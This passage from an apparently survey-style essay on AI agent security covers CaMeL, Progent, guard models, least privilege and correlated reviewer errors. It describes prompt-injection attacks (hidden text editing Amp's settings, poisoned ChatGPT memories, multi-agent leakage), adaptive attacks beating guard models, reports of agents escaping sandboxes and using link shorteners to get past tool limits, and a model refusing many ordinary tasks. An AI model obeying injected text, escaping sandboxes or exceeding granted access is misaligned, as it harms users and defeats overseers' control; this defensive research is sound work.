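When a user clicks "always allow", the agent's software remembers the decision. In the 1975 example, a remembered decision was dangerous because an employee had since lost his authority, but with an agent it can become unsafe even if nobody's authority has changed. At nine o'clock, when the assistant has read nothing, a bookkeeper might give it permission to send email. By noon it may have read the payroll file and forty messages from strangers. Tallam's design takes this history into account, so an agent that has read confidential material can lose the right to send anything outside for the rest of the session.

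The agent must also be unable to change what the system remembers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's programming agent, in which hidden text made the agent edit its own settings file and add commands to the list that runs without approval. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app lasted across conversations because the malicious instructions were saved in "Memories", where the app stores what it has learned about the user. In both cases the software later treated an attacker's text as the user's choice. Designers can prevent the Amp attack by keeping the settings where the agent can't write. They could also make approvals expire, although people soon tire of renewing them.

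### Planning before reading

The best-known attempt to build complete mediation into an agent is Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. In that design, one language model takes the user's instructions and has tools, while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools. The first model can refer to the second's output by a name, such as "email summary 1", but never sees the contents.

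*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the invoices that arrived this week.

1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the week's messages, extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each, and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
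3. When the program needs something from a message, the interpreter gives the text to a separate reading model. This model has no tools and returns only the values the program asked for.
4. The interpreter stores each value with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that receives the tool call, its inputs and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

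Suppose one of the messages contains a hidden order to email the customer list to a stranger. The order has no effect, because the planning model wrote the program before anything read the message, and the program has no line that sends email. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. The hidden text can still influence the values that the reading model returns, for example by substituting a fraudster's account number. To catch this, a policy can use the labels to refuse any payment whose account number came from an email instead of the company's list of approved suppliers.

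One example rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that rule the assistant could never pay an emailed invoice, because the amount is always in the email. To let the assistant pay these invoices, the company has to accept amounts from emails, even inflated ones.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing design, reports a run of CaMeL's published code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

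*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the banking tasks. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but also the most damaging to ordinary work on four of five models. All three groups compared CaMeL with their own designs, and the results depend on how they set it up. Still, they agree that CaMeL provides strong security but greatly reduces the ordinary work an agent can complete.

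Some tasks fail because a policy forbids something the task needs. Others, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address", can't be planned in advance because the steps depend on what is on the list. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user made this kind of request, and the planning model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the instructions in the file. This let whoever wrote the file choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded that way when the policies were off.

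Garby and colleagues also examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack to see which part of the design stops the attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needs a step that would not normally be in the plan, so it fails even without labels. Only the other 47 test the policies. A high score on the benchmark is therefore mostly evidence that planning before reading works, and weaker evidence that tracking data does.

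### Labels that spread

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which restricts where information may go after a program has read it. The rule for combining labels is simple. If a model reads x and y and produces z, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

So z has every source that either input had, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it.

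Suppose the assistant summarises price lists from 40 suppliers, and each list may be read only by the company and the supplier that sent it. Only the company may then read the summary, so the assistant can't email supplier A even a sentence that concerns only supplier A. If the summary goes into the assistant's notes, and the notes into every later prompt, everything the assistant writes from then on has the same restriction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. It is less of a problem in ordinary programs, because software can track each value separately through each calculation. A language model mixes all its inputs, and nobody can yet tell reliably which input affected which word, so the safe assumption is that every input affected every word.

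The same paper suggests several directions for research. Labels could record how much information an output carries about each input. Researchers could also remove an input to see whether the agent would have acted differently, or trace the input's influence inside the model. In the meantime, designers can reduce the problem by giving the model one price list at a time.

They can also allow exceptions. Declassification permits a particular release of secret information, and endorsement lets a program treat an untrusted value as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, the bookkeeper might look at an invoice and endorse its amount. A valid digital signature is not enough to justify endorsement, because it proves only who sent something, and an honest supplier's account may have been hacked.

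Garby and colleagues built endorsement into a small programming language, LLMbda, and used it to write an agent called Randori. The planning model selects which values to endorse before the agent reads any real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack but also stops the agent from paying when the file is genuine.

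They also found mistakes in CaMeL's tracking. In one example, a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" unless a bank balance is above some amount. If the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret. If the program then sends an email only when the marker is "yes", the email reveals that the balance is above that amount. An instruction in an email could not simply add these lines to the plan, so the flaw matters mainly when the planning model is mistaken or compromised. CaMeL's tracking also doesn't cover the loop that lets the planning model try again after an error, so information can leak through it. Randori corrects its program in a simulated environment before running it on real data. Its language comes with a proof, checked in Lean, that rules out mistakes like the one with the marker.

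### Whole plans, teams of agents, and screens

CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule that something must happen eventually. For example, if the company requires the assistant to record every payment in the ledger, the assistant breaks the rule by finishing without making the entry, not by making any single call. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of its possible states, and an existing model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The method may reject some safe plans because it assumes that a loop could run any number of times.

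Another weakness appears when agents give each other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three agents, each protected individually with CaMeL, were asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treats whatever it receives as its user's request. The third agent therefore treated the hidden instruction as part of that request and planned its work accordingly.

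Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new arrangement. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the new arrangement lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these drops were only 13.4 and 0.85 points, so CaMeL may lower completion rates less as models improve.

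Better models also resist more attacks on their own. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these attacks were fixed and that stronger ones have beaten every leading model tested. In the same test, 1.5 percent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, which also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because the benchmark looked suspicious.

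Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work through a screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The adapted version completed 28 percent of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without these restrictions on the first attempt, and 57 percent when given five attempts.

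An attacker still couldn't add steps to these plans, but could influence which of the planned steps the agent took. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious website. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm the first model's reading of the page, but attacks got past both defenses.

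### Guard models as the checker

A company can avoid this redesign by leaving the agent as it is and adding a guard model to check its inputs or actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes CaMeL, which changes how an agent is built, from methods that monitor the agent. A guard model can also make judgements that a short policy can't, such as whether $4,900 is a strange price for a box of pens.

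A guard model makes a poor reference monitor because it is a trained model with no exact specification to check it against. It also usually has to read the attacker's text, which may fool it as easily as it fools the agent.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them:

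- Against three guard models (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor), the success rate was above 90 percent. Against a fourth, PIGuard, it was 71 percent.
- Two defences that rearrange or mark the text a model reads had let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's standard attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 95 percent of the time.
- For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2 to 96 percent.
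- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious similarities. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time, and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked.

More than 500 people also took part in a public competition to break some of the defences. In the scenarios where the researchers compared methods, the participants together succeeded every time, and an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

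These attackers had a lot of computing power, and those attacking the guard models could see the guard's confidence score, which a criminal usually can't. Ma and colleagues therefore tested a weaker attacker, which learned only whether its attempts succeeded and had six rounds to improve them. Its success rate against PIGuard still rose from 0 to 28 percent on an agent using GPT-4o mini. PIGuard also prevented the agents from completing many ordinary tasks, because it removed harmless text they needed.

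Attacks got past PIGuard 54 percent of the time when the user's request left the choice of action to a document, compared with 17 percent when the user specified everything. For example, if the agent is supposed to do whatever is on a to-do list, an attacker can add an item that looks no different from the others.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested enforced a policy on actions from outside the model, so their study is not evidence against designs like CaMeL. Several of the researchers had helped to create CaMeL and may have welcomed a contrast between the two kinds of defence, but Ma and colleagues tested both kinds and found the same contrast. For three other designs that restrict what an agent can do, attack success stayed at or below 11 percent even on the vaguest requests. Two of these, Progent and Ma and colleagues' own ROPE, reduced the completion of ordinary tasks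 by at most 7 points, so not every system-level defence reduces it as much as CaMeL does.

Guard models are still worth having. They are easy to add, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A better one may also be possible. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor that, like CaMeL, splits the work between two roles, one that reads the untrusted text and another that gives the verdict. The attacker's text then doesn't reach the second role directly, but it could still cause the first to pass on a false report.

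### Checking actions or checking reasoning

Tallam's design extends checks beyond each access to seven points in an agent's work, from forming the plan to writing the audit record. The argument for this is that a series of permitted actions can together produce a result that nobody permitted. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records, write summaries and send email can combine these actions to send the records to a stranger.

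A monitor can catch this without examining the agent's reasoning, by tracking that the agent has read the records and blocking the email. Examining the plan can catch the problem earlier, but only if the plan determines what the agent will do. CaMeL's interpreter runs exactly the program that the planning model wrote, so checking the program covers everything that can follow. Most agents write a plan but choose each action as they go. A model may write a harmless plan and then request something else, because it made a mistake or read a malicious message in between. Checking its reasoning can give useful warnings, but the monitor still needs to check its actions.

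Checking actions also works regardless of why the model requested them, whereas someone who relies on reading the model's reasoning has to recognise when the model has been deceived, is confused or has bad aims.

### Eleven attacks, by principle

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists 11 real attacks in a table and marks complete mediation as violated in three of them. The paper's written descriptions include a few violations that the table leaves out.

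| Principle | Attacks marked in the table | Added in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | All 11 | None |
| Least privilege | 6: Microsoft Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix | ChatGPT's memory |
| Complete mediation | 3: Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa | Cursor |
| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2: ChatGPT's memory, Amp | Cursor |
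| Allowing for human error | 2: ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix | None |

The count for complete mediation depends on judgement and could reasonably be higher. The paper classifies Claude Code's "ping" flaw as excessive privilege, but the address lookup was also an unchecked access.

In all three attacks marked for complete mediation, the harm came through text that the agent produced. A link written by Copilot sent private data to the attacker when the user clicked it. DeepSeek's chatbot decoded a hidden script, which then ran in the user's browser and stole the key to their account. In Terminal DiLLMa, control codes in a model's answer took over the window where the user was reading it. An interpreter that checks only tool calls would miss all three, unless its designers also treated showing text to the user as an action to check.

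## Least privilege when the task is not fixed in advance

In six of those 11 attacks, the agent had more privileges than it needed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle allows a program only the privileges "necessary to complete the job", so whoever grants them has to know what the job is. The programmers who split OpenSSH's server could list in advance which requests its network process may make to the monitor, because that process does the same few things at every login. An agent's job comes from a request that somebody types, and it may change while the agent is working.

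*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android phone apps. An app generally has one purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs from a list and show them to the user at installation. No developer can do this for an agent, because the task is not known until the user describes it. The system has to work out the permissions from that description and adjust them as the task develops.

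Saltzer and Schroeder already thought it was relatively easy to design a system with fixed permissions, but much harder to design one in which running programs could request changes to them. To find out whether a user could ever read a file, one would have to check whether the user can read it now, can change the list of readers, can change who may change that list, and so on.

### Permissions fixed in advance

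The simplest approach is to grant an agent a fixed set of permissions when the user connects a service. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets another program access an account without learning its password. The service divides its operations into groups called scopes, and the program requests the scopes it needs.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested for several services and found six cases of excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised as read-only, but its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails.

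Even the narrowest available scope may allow more than the task requires. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026), an agent that needs only one operation, listing a user's Google Analytics accounts, has to receive permission for at least 73. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, objects that a user who asks an agent to send Bob $100 has to let it make transfers in general. The paper proposes that the request should authorize only the operations it implies.

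The skills that people add to agents are more like phone apps because each has a fairly definite purpose. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, almost 10 percent, had excessive privileges. SkillGuard, which Pan and colleagues tested, requires each skill to have an Android-style manifest declaring the permissions it needs. A shell command's name may reveal little about what the command does, so when a skill runs one, a small agent examines the command and any script it uses to infer the necessary permissions.

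Pan and colleagues' permission categories covered 99.93 percent of the protected objects, such as files and websites, found in 1,260 real skills. A manifest can therefore describe nearly everything a skill uses, but their attack tests showed that the permissions may still be too broad.

### Finding the smallest set

MiniScope chooses permissions for each request. The agent submits a list of the tool calls it plans to make, and ordinary software looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers them all. A scope has a higher weight if it permits more operations. The software then asks the user for any permissions the agent doesn't already have.

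Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always work, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that permits them. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose scopes. Three leading commercial models of 2025 matched MiniScope's choice for 70 to 83 percent of requests, and two open models did so for 20 to 34 percent. MiniScope's calculation added only 1 to 6 percent to the running time. The requests were synthetic, so the models might do better or worse on real ones.

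Xu points out that there may be no single smallest set of permissions that is sufficient for a task. A set is sufficient if it allows every operation the task needs, and it is smaller than another set if the other allows all the same operations and more. Two sufficient sets may each allow an operation that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

Suppose an agent needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permission that allows this covers 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. Another covers 565 operations across 27 services but only allows reading. A program that picks the permission with the fewest operations, as MiniScope does, would pick the first, but a company that fears losing data might prefer the second.

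Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for 30 to 33 percent of tasks built from Microsoft's published permissions, and for 3.2 percent of those built from Google's. The tasks came from the structure of the permission tables, so the figures don't measure how often working agents have this problem. When it arises, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

### From a sentence to a set of rules

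*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls which tools an agent can call and the details of each call. A language model writes rules for the user's task, and ordinary software enforces them, refusing any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. The model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
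2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes three more permissions: reading emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack.
3. The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is "alice", so the model limits posting to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this deceives the model, it may propose a rule that allows sending email.

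Before any change takes effect, Progent compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. It uses a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of rules ever allows something that the other forbids. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the new policy is no broader when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies changes like the one in step 3. The changes in steps 2 and 4 would allow new actions, so they need approval. A deceived model therefore can't expand the agent's permissions without that approval.

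The agent ends up with four permissions, and the translation could have gone wrong in most of them:

| Permission | Limit | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Search emails | Alice's address and the subject "TODOs for the week" | Last week's list may have the same subject |
| Read emails | The 20 most recent | The user may have meant today's emails, or this month's |
| Look up the Slack account | None | Little, since it only reads the user's own details |
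| Post to Slack | Only to "alice", with any text | The summary may include a password from one of the emails |

Step 2 is the most dangerous because whoever wrote the to-do list helped decide what the agent may do. If an attacker had broken into Alice's email account and written the list, the new permissions would need the same approval. The solver can show that the new permissions are broader, but not whether the user would want them.

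Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Attack success fell this far even though the researchers automatically approved every request for broader permissions, as a careless user might. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

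In another AgentDojo test, rules based only on the user's request, with no later changes, reduced attack success to 2.5 percent. This suggests that most of the benchmark's requests were clear enough to turn into rules at the start. Requests like the one about Alice's email are harder, though Progent also performed fairly well on vague requests in Ma and colleagues' tests.

### Checking the translation

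Progent's software enforces the rules exactly, but a model writes them. A company could have a second model check the rules, but that model would also have to guess what the user meant and would have the same weaknesses as any guard model.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes three unsolved problems that stand in the way of checking whether the rules match the request:

- Somebody has to define the terms that the request leaves vague, such as "recent", "sensitive" or "trusted".
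- The comparison has to become reliable, perhaps by restricting how people phrase requests or what the rules can express. A form that asks how many emails to read, for example, leaves less to interpret than the word "recent".
- The translator needs a known limit on how far its rules can depart from the request, and has to be able to update the rules as the task changes.

Until somebody solves these problems, people can write the most important rules themselves. Progent lets an organization set fixed rules that the model's rules can't override. The company with the invoice assistant could forbid payments over $5,000 with such a rule, and a mistranslated request could not remove the limit.

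### Short-lived agents that know less

Least privilege can also limit the data an agent receives. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called AgentSandbox, in which a permanent agent keeps the user's personal data and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent and gives it only the data that a component called the data minimizer selects as necessary. Other components check what the temporary agent exchanges with outside services and what it reports back. The system deletes the temporary agent when the task ends, so malicious instructions it has picked up are less likely to affect later tasks.

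Suppose a user asks an AI system to book a trip to Paris, and a flight search returns hidden instructions to pay a $500 fee and email the user's social security number to a stranger. A temporary agent that never received the number can't reveal it. The fee is harder to prevent because the agent needs to be able to pay for the flight, so the system also has to check who receives the money.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox completed 82.00 percent of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 83.81 percent for an undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 4.34 percent of the time against AgentSandbox. Without a defense, they succeeded 44.35 percent of the time on average, according to the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives this rate as 58.84 percent, but that figure is the share of ordinary tasks the undefended agent completed while under attack.

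The improvement is still large, but Zhang and colleagues tested the defense against one standard type of attack, which did not adapt to it. The data minimizer also follows instructions that the system refines by trial and error, so it may sometimes give the temporary agent too much data.

### Authority under a fixed ceiling

Some agents run for months, storing memories, acquiring new skills and delegating work to other agents. By then, the agent may be very different from the one the user approved. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that the user set a ceiling B, which contains every effect the agent may ever have under that approval. The agent's active permissions at any time are

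active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B

The system can reduce these permissions freely, but it needs evidence to increase them, such as a record of successful work. Only the user can raise the upper limit on them. The approval also lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. If a coding agent switches to another company's model, for example, the monitor may suspend the approval even though the agent is requesting nothing new.

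Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can give it effects beyond the ceiling, provided that the monitor checks every action, never underestimates an action's effects, and is outside the agent's control. The guarantee is weaker below the ceiling, because an agent that runs its own tests may be able to produce the evidence for its own promotion. The user should therefore choose a ceiling they could tolerate the agent reaching.

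### Agents that go beyond their task

Agents often take more power than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of models and coding tools on requests missing important details. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, the agent crossed at least one boundary on what it should do. The agents usually guessed what the user wanted instead of stopping, and signs that an action could do widespread damage barely deterred them.

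Agents also get around explicit restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks at Anthropic in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96 percent. This suggests that some models crossed the boundary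 because nobody had explained it to them.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

O'Rahilly and Kaviani designed their scenarios to be tempting, so models may overreach less often in ordinary use. But a fifth to a third of cases is far too many for a company to leave valid passwords where an agent can get them and trust it not to use them.

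### The cost of generality

The more kinds of task an agent can do, the fewer permissions least privilege rules out. Suppose a company's systems offer 200 operations, and paying invoices needs five of them. An assistant that only pays invoices does not need the other 195. If the company wants one assistant for 40 kinds of task, each needing five operations, and fixes its permissions in advance, the assistant may need most of the 200. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this flexibility makes agents valuable but also tempts developers to grant broad permissions at the start.

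Granting permissions for each task can bring the number back down to five, and the system may not need to know the whole task in advance. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of Google operations in which an agent acquired permissions one step at a time. In about 99 percent of them, the final set of permissions was as small as it would have been if the agent had known every step from the start. But someone or something still has to decide whether each step belongs to the task, which is difficult if the request was only "deal with my inbox".

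General-purpose tools such as a command line weaken the principle further because they permit almost any action, however narrow the task. Removing them makes an agent safer but may leave it unable to finish its work. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

A company can partly avoid this problem by using several specialized agents instead of one general agent. Its invoice assistant would have no access to a browser, the command line or the payroll. But it would still need to read invoices and pay approved suppliers, so it could still pay a supplier for work the supplier never did.

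## Separation of privilege: two keys, two people, two models

Before paying a supplier, the company could require a second approval from somebody who knows whether the work was done. This is separation of privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" could defeat the protection.

Two keys achieve this only if whatever defeats one leaves the other working. Suppose a forged invoice deceives the assistant, and the bookkeeper checks the payment by reading the same invoice. One deception may be enough to get both approvals. A warehouse manager who looks for the goods on the shelves is a better second key. The second key need not be a person, because Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle wherever two or more conditions must hold before access is granted. For example, the payment service could also require a matching purchase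 order.

### The arithmetic of a second key

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve 1 percent of bad actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, they both approve 1 percent of 1 percent of bad actions, or 0.01 percent.

Reviewers who find the same cases difficult will make mistakes together more often than that. The correlation between their mistakes, ρ, is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. If each has an error rate of p, then

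P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the rate for independent reviewers, and the second is the covariance, which measures how much their mistakes coincide beyond chance. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31 percent, which is about 31 times the rate for independent reviewers.

| Reviewers | Bad actions approved, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 1,000 |
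| Two, correlation 0.3 | 307 |
| Two, correlation 0.01 | 20 |
| Two, independent | 10 |

A second reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first reviewer's is still useful, because the second stops 69 percent of the bad actions that the first lets through. But anyone who multiplied the two error rates would expect the second reviewer to stop 99 percent.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of better reviewers. If both error rates fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, independent reviewers make 100 times fewer joint mistakes. Reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 make only about ten times fewer.

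Showing that two reviewers rarely fail together takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that both approve the same bad action no more than 0.01 percent of the time, a company would have to test them on about 30,000 bad actions and find none that both approved. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

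A second key also blocks more good actions. If each reviewer independently refuses 5 percent of them, requiring both approvals blocks almost 10 percent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, a system runs several such versions at once and accepts the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this idea. Some safety systems were already relying on two versions. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs disagreed.

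Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them to work alone. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have predicted only about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

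About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Students at different universities shared failures, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the specification caused the shared failures, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

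The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle that contains three points. They used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Using different programming languages or different companies' agents did not prevent shared failures.

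Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this improvement probably came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The worst groups failed on 419 cases, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most programs in the group make.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30 percent.

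### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

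This statistic measures how similar two models' mistakes are when both are wrong, but a company with two reviewers also needs to know how often that happens. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Asked to choose the better of two responses, each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

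If two judges each err 8 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both err on about 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were independent. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because every good judge appears to err when the key is wrong. This effect is larger for accurate judges because they make few real mistakes.

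Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models and smaller open-weight models had an average error correlation of only 0.07. The smaller models were much less accurate, at about 66 percent. For reviewers with different error rates p and q, the formula becomes

P(both err) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

A leading model with an 8 percent error rate and a small one with a 34 percent error rate would both err on about 3.6 percent of cases, slightly less often than two leading models would. But they would agree on the right answer only 62 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the two leading models. A reviewer who decided by coin flip would be fully independent but would refuse half of all good actions.

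Models' errors may be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from approving payments, but 0.3 may be too low an estimate of the error correlation between two leading models.

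Requiring every reviewer to agree makes better use of a lone dissenter than voting does, because one objection stops the system instead of being outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but a vote would overrule that model if it were alone. With 15 reviewers, however, a system that requires unanimous approval would also stop often because one reviewer had made a mistake.

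Adding more models can't remove the mistakes that all of them make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail only 2.3 percent. Leading models now solve much harder mathematics, so faults in the answer key or the automatic grading may explain some of the 17. Still, a company can't safely predict a whole panel's performance from how its members perform in pairs.

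### Two-person rules for missiles and model weights

The US Air Force kept the launch codes for a Titan II nuclear missile in a safe with two padlocks. Smith explains that the two members of the launch team had to unlock the safe together, and neither could launch the missile alone. The armed forces also apply two-person control to top-secret cryptographic material.

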